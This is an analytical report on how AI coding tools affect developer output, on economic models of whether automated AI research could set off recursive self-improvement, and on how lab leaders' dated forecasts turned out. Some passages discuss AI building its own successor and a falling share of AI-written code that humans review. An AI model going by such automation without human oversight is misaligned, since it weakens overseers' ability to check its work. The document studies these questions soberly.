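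The main weakness of these estimates is that developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Productive people may use more AI because they write more code, rather than write more code because they use AI. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, lower the estimated average effect of adoption from 42% to 14% or 18%, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. These methods probably underestimate the effect, because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general time trend rather than a result of AI.

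The engineers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, which is some evidence against a rise in sudden breakdowns, but this measure would miss faults that surface slowly. Fewer people were looking for such faults, as the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

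AI users also didn't pull further ahead of non-users after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, although METR measured a much longer time horizon for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5. This is a weak test because hardly any developers were working without AI by then, only 36 after Opus 4.6 came out.

### Microsoft's engineers and the conflicting studies

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a study inside Microsoft, found a smaller effect from adding newer tools. It examined engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. The study used 15 months of earlier data to model how their output moved with that of colleagues who never used either tool, then predicted what they would have produced without the agents. Over the next four months, they merged 24% more pull requests than predicted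 (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is not the total effect of AI.

These early users were volunteers, and some may have adopted an agent just as they got busier. The researchers repeated the analysis as if adoption had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, which makes a long-standing difference between the groups less likely. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

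Other studies have found different results. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite field experiments that found no significant change in merged pull requests and one that found a clear increase. They also cite a study led by He of Cursor in open-source projects, where the gains disappeared by the third month. At Microsoft the gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop well within the margin of error. The difference between the Cursor and Microsoft results may be due to newer tools, or to the Cursor study following projects rather than individual people.

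Researchers also measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 markers of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, while a single study typically uses five. A developer can take longer on a task and still merge more pull requests in a month, for example by running several agents at once.

### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

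Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed output through each stage of production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with the first generation, 140% with the first two and 180% with all three. The further a measure is from the writing of code, the smaller the gain:

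| Measure | Output with all three generations, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately. The main threat to this comparison is that people often try a new tool at the start of a busy period. To reduce this risk, the researchers required the matched developer to be active on the corresponding date. They found very small effects when they applied the method to two tools that don't use AI. Their data cover only public projects, and they could judge quality only indirectly.

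The study averages each person's percentage change, so its percentages also do not measure the change in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. The study found larger effects among less active developers, so total commits probably rose by less than 180%.

### Where the extra code gets held up

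Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Here *σ* again measures how easily one can replace the other, and *θ* is the weight of the earlier stage. If people's effort stays the same, an *A*-fold increase at one stage multiplies output at the next by

[*θ* · *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

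They estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is one half, a 2.8-fold increase at one stage raises output at the next by 24%, and an unlimited increase would raise it by only 26%. Once code is plentiful, even a large improvement in writing it can therefore add almost nothing to what a company delivers. But the estimate of *σ* comes from the shrinking gains themselves, so it cannot prove that human bottlenecks cause them, and some of the additional code may instead be worth less.

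The other studies give independent evidence of bottlenecks. At the company studied by He and colleagues, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other pull requests of the same size. Integration with old code is another obstacle. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

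Ordinary work also lacks the clear instructions of a benchmark task. Someone has to learn which unwritten rules the code must follow and talk to users about what they want, and faster coding doesn't shorten those conversations.

Finally, people have to want the software. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

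### From ordinary firms to AI labs

Demand is less of an obstacle at an AI lab, which can use a better training method as soon as its researchers confirm it works. Labs also use far more AI than most firms. The company in He's study spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in all of April 2026, about a third of what the median OpenAI researcher used in a single day in October. Since the heaviest users at that company gained the most, a typical gain of about 1.5 may be too low for a lab. The field data also end in spring 2026, so they don't cover the models that labs now use.

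*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public code repositories from AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. A person other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific people. For contributors who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Labs may review the code for their main models more carefully than the code in these public repositories.

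Labs also need computing power to test ideas, a limit that hardly affects an ordinary software company. Code and other work may therefore replace each other no more easily in AI research than on GitHub. If *σ* were 0.25 at Anthropic too, the equations that Kwa (2026) used would put researcher uplift at about 2.5 for the eightfold increase in code, and at almost exactly the same for the later 45-fold increase. But under those assumptions, producing 45 times the code would require coding to be about 250,000 times faster, which is absurd. Unless code replaces other work much more easily at Anthropic than on GitHub, this result strengthens the suspicion that much of the additional code contributes little to research.

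## Models of how faster coding could lead to self-improvement

Faster coding can speed up AI research once and then stop helping. The speedup becomes self-reinforcing only if the faster research produces AI that is better at research, and each round of improvement brings the next one sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. Even if AI did all of the research, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

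### The growth equation and its dividing line

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to AI, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of ability needs half as much computing power. Its growth rate is

*g* = *δ* · *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.

Here *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If *λ* is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the pace. The exponent *β* sets how quickly further gains become harder. With a fixed human staff and a *β* of 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a quarter.

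AI changes the equation by supplying the research effort. Suppose it can do all the research as well as people can. Doubling its efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so *R* = *C* · *A*, where *C* is computing power. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows, substituting this into the equation gives

*g* = *δ* · *C*^*λ* · *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

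With *C* fixed, growth speeds up by itself only if *λ* is greater than *β*. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is the "returns to research," and the dividing line is *r* = 1. Here is one case on each side, assuming that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

| *λ* | *β* | *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 3 months |
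| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 48 months |

In the first case, each doubling of the AI workforce raises the pace by 52% and the greater difficulty lowers it by 24%, for a net gain of 15%. In the second, the greater difficulty has the larger effect, and the pace falls by 13%.

The doubling times in the first case add up to less than eight years, so efficiency would become infinite within that time, which nobody expects. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such a curve requires the time for one trip around the loop to shrink toward zero. A large training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Labs can shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much time this can save.

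Published central estimates of *r* run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and most of their ranges include 1. Using estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months if there were no other bottlenecks.

### When experiments need chips

That projection leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on substitutability, or how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Additional researchers might design experiments carefully enough to need fewer of them. But if every idea still needs a large training run, they will mostly wait for chips.

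Economists measure this with a number called *σ*, which Kwa's model of code and other work also uses. The table shows how much research effort rises when labor increases but the number of chips does not, if labor and chips start out equally important.

| How well labor replaces chips | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (*σ* = 0.5) | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| Moderately (*σ* = 1) | 3.2× | 10× | 100× |
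| Well (*σ* = 2) | 4.3× | 30× | 2,550× |

In the first row, no amount of labor can more than double research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that whenever *σ* is below 1, an explosion without more chips requires ideas to get easier to find as research advances. If they did, a fixed staff of humans could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. In the middle row, an explosion remains possible, but *r* has to exceed 2 instead of 1, and none of the central estimates is that high.

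Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to wages, the labs bought far more computing power per employee. If computing power itself is the input, the estimate of *σ* is 2.58, which means that labor and computing power can easily replace each other.

But the models were growing too, so a test at nearly full size needed increasing amounts of computation. If the input is the number of such tests, its price rose faster than wages, yet the labs spent a growing share of their money on it, as firms do when they have no good substitute. This version gives a *σ* of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

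The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no yearly figures for research computing. They took a ratio from one press report, which put OpenAI's research computing at a third of its training computing in 2024, and applied it to every lab and every year. This effectively assumes that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Both results could be unreliable if the true ratio changed over the decade, though an error in a constant ratio would matter little.

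Whether faster coding leads to self-improvement depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a lab could run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. That fixed advantage would raise the limit on progress but not remove it, so AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large models.

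One study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. This gives some reason to doubt that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could repeat most of that progress.

### How close the loop is now

AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues divide the current feedback loop into three links. More research effort raises efficiency, greater efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models add research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three links' strengths is greater than 1.

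They set the first link at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must then roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

The observed figure is lower, at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain from AI in the spring of 2026, though that survey result was probably too high. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over those 16 points.

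This calculation suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but either of two plausible changes to its inputs would reverse that conclusion. First, the 9% is an average, and the latest points may have added more than the early ones. If the gain went from 1.6-fold to fourfold over the last five points, each of those points added about 20%. Second, some estimates of efficiency growth are as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, the first link is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which is below the observed 9%.

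A third change works in the opposite direction. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would weaken the first link. METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" in a note on the work and says its researchers cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

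### Efficiency, capability and METR's tasks

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli argues that the standard equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

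An intelligence explosion requires improvements in both AI efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress, in line with Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers has to cover more tasks. Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns, and both have to exceed 1 for an explosion to occur.

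For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate by that of research staff, both as continuous annual rates, which gives 0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because no lab has published a full list of its research tasks with ratings of how far AI has automated each one, so Tadepalli uses METR's data as a stand-in. The human completion times of 96 METR tasks show how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, and the time horizon shows how far along that range AI has come. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. If people now do half of the work, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

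The horizon's growth rate since 2023 is 1.93 a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to better software. With a steepness of 1.31 for the task lengths and a *σ* of 0.61 between tasks, the capability returns are

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5.

Efficiency is therefore the more likely bottleneck. Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

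The capability estimate assumes that METR's tasks represent how researchers spend their time, which is doubtful. METR chose the tasks to test AI, and the suite has few long ones partly because they are hard to build and time. If real research contains more long tasks, each doubling automates less of it. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, a doubling automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%.

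Anthropic's own records also suggest slower automation. In the figures Chan and colleagues cite, the share of research and development not led by Claude fell from about 99% to 74% between March and August 2026. Using that rate instead of the METR-based one lowers the capability returns to just under 1. The comparison is rough, because leading a task is a stricter standard than being able to do it, but it casts doubt on the supposedly safe condition.

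Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips that experiments need, so its 49% doesn't reflect the limit that Whitfill and Wu studied. The model counts AI with better research judgment than any human only as greater efficiency, an omission that works in the opposite direction.

### The case that coding leads to self-improvement soon

AI research is done mostly on computers, and many of its results are easy to score. Chan and colleagues therefore expect it to be one of the first kinds of work that AI automates. The group includes OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Clark, as well as the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading lab's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that a lab can expand such a workforce far faster than a university can train people,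 though these AI systems would still have to run experiments and collect data.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that a narrow skill at AI research can produce general gains, in reply to skeptics who say coding is only a narrow part of intelligence. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for images and much else. Patel also cites a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering data and generating it artificially. Machine learning researchers do that work without being experts in other fields, so AI could plausibly take it over.

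Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that the hard part is defining a measure that a model can't game. Patel proposes several, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These are sensible measures, but a lab can use them only after training the model, so it is still limited by chips and time.

The gains could also run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt," in which AI improves one part of the process until another part limits overall progress. Some parts are also close to their natural limits. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can get at most twice as fast.

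### The case that it does not

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop can run for long on a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives such a software-only explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50% and expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, to disappear quickly once AI does all the research. Erdil doesn't rule this out but thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence. That caution seems justified, since the estimates of both *r* and *σ* fall on both sides of their dividing lines.

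In fields such as biology, data from the world is the harder of Erdil's two limits to escape. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that feedback in such fields can be slow and costly. AI research gets much of its feedback from computers, so the loop could speed up programming, mathematics and AI research while other abilities lag. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would meet many definitions of RSI without producing AGI.

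Another objection, from the writer Eryk Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that recent gains come largely from training on tasks that software can check, and skill at those tasks does not show that a model can direct research. Salvaggio adds that a closed loop of self-improvement needs varied ideas, but the agents in a team are usually copies of one model and tend to converge on the same ones.

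Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment in which agents received the research questions of unpublished papers and had to design and run their own studies. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed at the research, and they kept pursuing approaches that were plainly not working. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and skeptics often expected ideas to be harder to automate than execution. Two of the researchers interviewed said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones.

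AI's judgment may be improving too. Anthropic's test of research decisions showed clear progress within months, at least at moments when the human had chosen badly. People could also keep choosing the problems while AI does the rest. Research would still go faster, but its pace would then depend on how many good choices a limited number of people can make. Anthropic forecasts that the trend leads to AI building its own successor, provided there is "enough compute."

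### Observations that would separate the models

A useful tool can double the pace of progress once, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep raising it without more people or chips. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is consistent with both. A faster pace alone cannot show which is happening, because the labs' staff and chips are also growing.

| What to observe | If the loop sustains itself | If it runs into limits |
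|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency when staff and chips grow more slowly | Keeps rising | Falls |
| Progress after doubling AI labor with the same chips | Much faster | Barely faster |
| Research gain per point on the capability index | Stays above the threshold of about 15% | Stays below it |
| AI's contributions to research | Include new model designs and choices of direction | Mostly faster code and other quickly checked work |

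Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs test the second row directly by giving teams random amounts of labor and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling both helps far more than doubling either alone, labor and computing power are poor substitutes for each other.

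For the first row, Tadepalli recommends tracking how quickly the cost of running frontier models falls at a fixed level of performance. The labs would also have to disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the money spent running AI, which pays for the AI systems that do research.

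## Lab leaders' dated predictions and their outcomes

The models of self-improvement leave the timing open, so much of the case for near-term AGI rests on lab leaders' judgment. Enough of their forecast dates have passed to check that judgment. Their forecasts about particular kinds of work have mostly come true, though one was up to a year late, but their forecasts of AI that is generally more capable than people have either failed or are still open.

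### How to grade a forecast

A forecast can be graded only if it has a date and a checkable outcome. Altman gave neither when he said in February 2025 that systems pointing to AGI "are coming into view," as quoted by Barfield (2025) in *Startups and academics clash*. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) puts the company's systems closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher, but no one can measure that percentage.

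We grade each prediction on its original wording, regardless of what the speaker said later. We measure lateness from the last date the speaker allowed. We give little credit for a forecast that something "may" or "could" happen, even if it does, because the forecast would not have been wrong otherwise.

| Speaker | Made | Prediction | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | March 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any single human | 2025 | Missed |
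| Altman | January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | 2025 | True at AI labs, later elsewhere |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June–September 2025 | 8 to 12 months late at Anthropic |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Not reached at Anthropic |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" emerges | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Nearly due, partly met |
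| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | On time, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | AI makes very small discoveries | 2026 | Met and exceeded |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | AI makes more significant discoveries | 2028 and beyond | Over a year early |
| Pachocki | Spring 2026 | No system yet that improves models or solves alignment on request | End of 2026 | Holding |

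### Ninety percent of the code

On March 10, 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said programmers would still decide what an app should do and whether its design was secure.

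Soon afterward, a photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) omitted the "may" and described Amodei as predicting that AI would write all code within a year.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He was answering a question about employment, so the natural reading is the whole software industry. The prediction was wrong even if he meant only Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written seven months after the talk, estimated that AI wrote about half of the company's merged code. The share was around 90% on a minority of teams, and perhaps across the company when also counting single-use scripts.

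Around the same time, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's more careful count four months later was over 80% of merged code. The company's figure for September was over 90%, so by that measure the forecast was eight to twelve months late.

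Redwood Research also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. It took "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months, and so roughly a 65% chance of success within six. On that reading, Amodei gave a 35% chance to what happened. A skeptic who had given it 70% would have put twice the probability on the true outcome, so someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should now favor the skeptic by two to one. That is a modest penalty, and a forecaster who gives 65% odds should miss about a third of the time.

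The skeptic's revised estimate of 9 to 15 months from the original talk was also somewhat optimistic, or about right if Anthropic crossed 90% soon after May. Redwood Research was more troubled by the later claim of "absolutely true" than by the missed date. A leader who misses a date by some months is still useful to listen to, but is harder to learn from after saying that the date was met.

Nobody appears to have published an industry-wide count comparable to Anthropic's. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post written one year after the forecast, guesses that AI was by then writing 90% or more of new lines, but offers no measurement. The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues allows a rough estimate for the keenest users, whose output of lines rose 17.3-fold. If they typed no more by hand than before, AI wrote at least 94% of their code (16.3/17.3). The study's averages do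 not measure total output, however. The forecast may have come true for heavy users of agents by 2026, but for the industry as a whole it was at least several months late and remains unconfirmed.

### A research intern by September 2026

OpenAI announced its goal of an automated research intern in a livestream in late October 2025. Altman wrote afterward, "We may totally fail at this goal," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, Pachocki presented a roadmap describing the intern as a system that could significantly accelerate researchers' work by using massive computation. The goal had a firm date but no list of tasks, success rate or outside judge.

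The definition of an AI research intern became more specific in the spring. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described a system that could take on "a small number of specific research problems by itself." Pachocki, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, described a system that could take over tasks "that would take a person a few days." In a podcast interview published by The Transcript Desk, in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he said that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions must be. A person might give the intern a particular idea for improving a model, or ask it to run an evaluation differently. He thought OpenAI already had the necessary components and mostly needed to combine them.

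When OpenAI declared success on September 6, 2026, its definition of the intern was a system that does "well-defined" research tasks "under human direction." Some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The change from "by itself" to "under human direction" is a smaller retreat than it looks, because "by itself" was a reporter's phrase and Pachocki had always expected people to supply the ideas. Still, as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out, OpenAI was judging its own work by its own definition and on its own data.

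Most of those measurements track activity, such as spending on agents, runtime and the number of experiments. The success rate on delegated tasks comes closest to the definition, but the longest tasks with a result in OpenAI's text would take a person four to eight hours, well short of a few days. Extrapolating a METR-style curve through OpenAI's two October rates of unaided success, 46% and 35%, gives a success rate of about 17% on a task that would take a person three eight-hour days.

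That estimate is shaky, and it is based on a stricter test than OpenAI's, since a system "under human direction" may receive help. OpenAI's definition also has no minimum success rate, so an agent that completes one of every six three-day tasks counts as able to do them. Few people would keep a human intern with that record, though an agent can try again the same night.

Some evidence from daily work supports the verdict. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. In July, the senior researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Pachocki, who a year earlier did not even use autocomplete, said in March that AI could do experiments in a weekend that had once taken him a week of coding, but he would not yet let it design a complex system.

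By OpenAI's own wording, it delivered the AI intern on time. This is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct ordinary forecast would be, because a company can assign staff and chips to its own goal and decide when the work is good enough.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI," clause by clause

In March 2025, Anthropic made a much broader forecast than either of these in a submission to the US government on AI policy. It wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). The summary on its website is firmer and slightly earlier, stating that "we expect" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Four days after the date on the submission, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that it would take two, three or maybe four years, with 70 or 80 percent confidence. The latest dates allowed by these three versions differ by more than two years. The website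 version is the one to grade, because it commits the company to an expectation and a date.

Powerful AI, as Anthropic defined it, has four properties, and a system needs all of them.

One prediction was that AI would **match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines**, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. In mathematics, it probably has. An unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which specialists had failed to solve for generations. Comparable results are harder to find in biology or engineering, because ideas there often have to pass slow physical tests. Great scientists are also known for choosing good problems, and Favaro and Clark wrote in June that Claude still fell well short of people at that. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a project on weak models supervising stronger ones, and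 even there people had chosen the question.

**Using every interface available to a person doing digital work.** AI agents can operate a mouse, a keyboard and a browser, but the prediction covers all interfaces, which is a harder standard to meet. In its note on limitations, METR put time horizons for operating a computer by sight far below those for software, though the autumn's models may have closed some of that gap.

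One clause of the prediction was that AI would work through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed, as a highly capable employee would. In July 2026, Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), reported that AI could complete week-long programming tasks, citing MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which an agent can use a program but has to write its own version from scratch. The Fermat proof took a team of agents 11 days. These results meet the clause for software and mathematics tasks that can be checked automatically. In OpenAI's everyday research, agents still often need help with a day's work, so the comparison with a highly capable employee is generous.

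**Controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.** In Import AI, Clark also reported that a model from Anthropic, his own company, had completed robot tasks 20 times faster than a previous human record. But the clause requires only the ability to interface with machines, so a demonstration is enough to meet it.

As of December 5, the forecast has a few months left. Its last clause has come true and the middle two have partly come true, so the outcome depends mainly on the first. Unless strong results soon appear in several more sciences, Anthropic will have been right about mathematics and software but too early about most other disciplines. Its forecast would still be far better than one that expected little change.

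The expected date has also moved back by about a year in ten months. In March 2025, Anthropic's website said it expected powerful AI within about two years, and in January 2026 Amodei wrote in an essay that it could be two years away. The comparison is slightly unfair because Amodei's essay described a possibility, while the website gave a central guess. Both dates also fall within the range Amodei gave at the Council. In 2025, Redwood Research worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if early 2027 turned out to be wrong, which spring 2027 will also test.

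### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

Altman wrote in a blog post in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. This was roughly right inside the AI labs. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's engineers were merging 2.5 times as much code per person as in 2024. The prediction was probably some months early for ordinary firms. METR's first trial found that AI slowed down experienced developers outside the labs in early 2025, and at a software company that ordered its engineers to double their output, the steepest rise came in early 2026.

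Musk's forecasts have the worst record. In 2020, he expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024, he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At Davos in January 2026, he gave later dates for both, the end of 2026 or at the latest 2027 for the first, and 2030 or 2031 for the second. Musk never said how to test whether an AI is smarter than any single human, but AI would not have passed any reasonable test of that by the end of 2025.

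In March 2025, Hassabis spoke of AGI-like abilities emerging over the next five to ten years. Ten months later, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, using his demanding definition. His timeline has changed little, and if anything has become shorter. None of his AGI forecasts has come due, so although he looks more careful than his rivals, his forecasts are as untested as Musk's latest ones.

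### Forecasts that were too cautious

OpenAI's forecasts about discoveries, by contrast, were too cautious. In November 2025, it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Pachocki said in spring 2026 that OpenAI's internal models had already come up with some minor but useful ideas. By September 2026, one of them had solved Navier–Stokes, a significant discovery. OpenAI had not ruled out earlier discoveries, so its forecast was not strictly wrong, but this one came more than a year sooner than anyone planning around 2028 would have expected.

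In his spring interview, Pachocki said he did not expect anyone in 2026 to be able to tell a system to "go solve alignment" and have it do so. With less than a month left in the year, the forecast has held so far, as people at OpenAI still set its research priorities. Pachocki otherwise expects rapid progress, and this more cautious forecast attracted little attention.

### What the misses have in common

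The forecasts about particular kinds of work were off by about a year at most, except for the discoveries that came more than a year early. Musk's forecast for 2025 is already 11 months overdue and hasn't come true, so we don't yet know how late it will be. Averaging only the forecasts that have come true would therefore understate how late the leaders' forecasts are.

Narrow forecasts probably do better partly because they require the speaker to be specific, as a count of merged code does. But they also looked less far ahead. Amodei's 90% forecast covered six months and the intern goal covered 11 months, while "powerful AI" covered about two years. Any forecaster does worse over longer periods. Comparing narrow and broad forecasts over the same period would separate the two explanations, but the labs have made few that can be compared this way.

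The definitions in these predictions changed over time, and each change made success easier to claim. Amodei's "the code" was narrowed to the code of Anthropic and some partners, and then to that of many teams. The description of the research intern came to include "well-defined" tasks and human direction. These changes need not reflect bad faith, since people learn what they meant by a vague goal as they approach it, but they are a reason to record a forecast's wording on the day it is made.

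A success rate would mean very little with only about ten forecasts from five people and their companies. The forecasts also aren't independent, because the speakers watch the same trends and a single advance in training methods could make several forecasts come true at once.

### Which predictions people remember

The blogger behind Daring Fireball set a calendar reminder to revisit Amodei's 90% forecast after a year because he expected it to look laughable by then. When he returned to it, he found it too facile but not laughable. People check only bold claims this way, so any collection of predictions made from memory contains too many famous failures.

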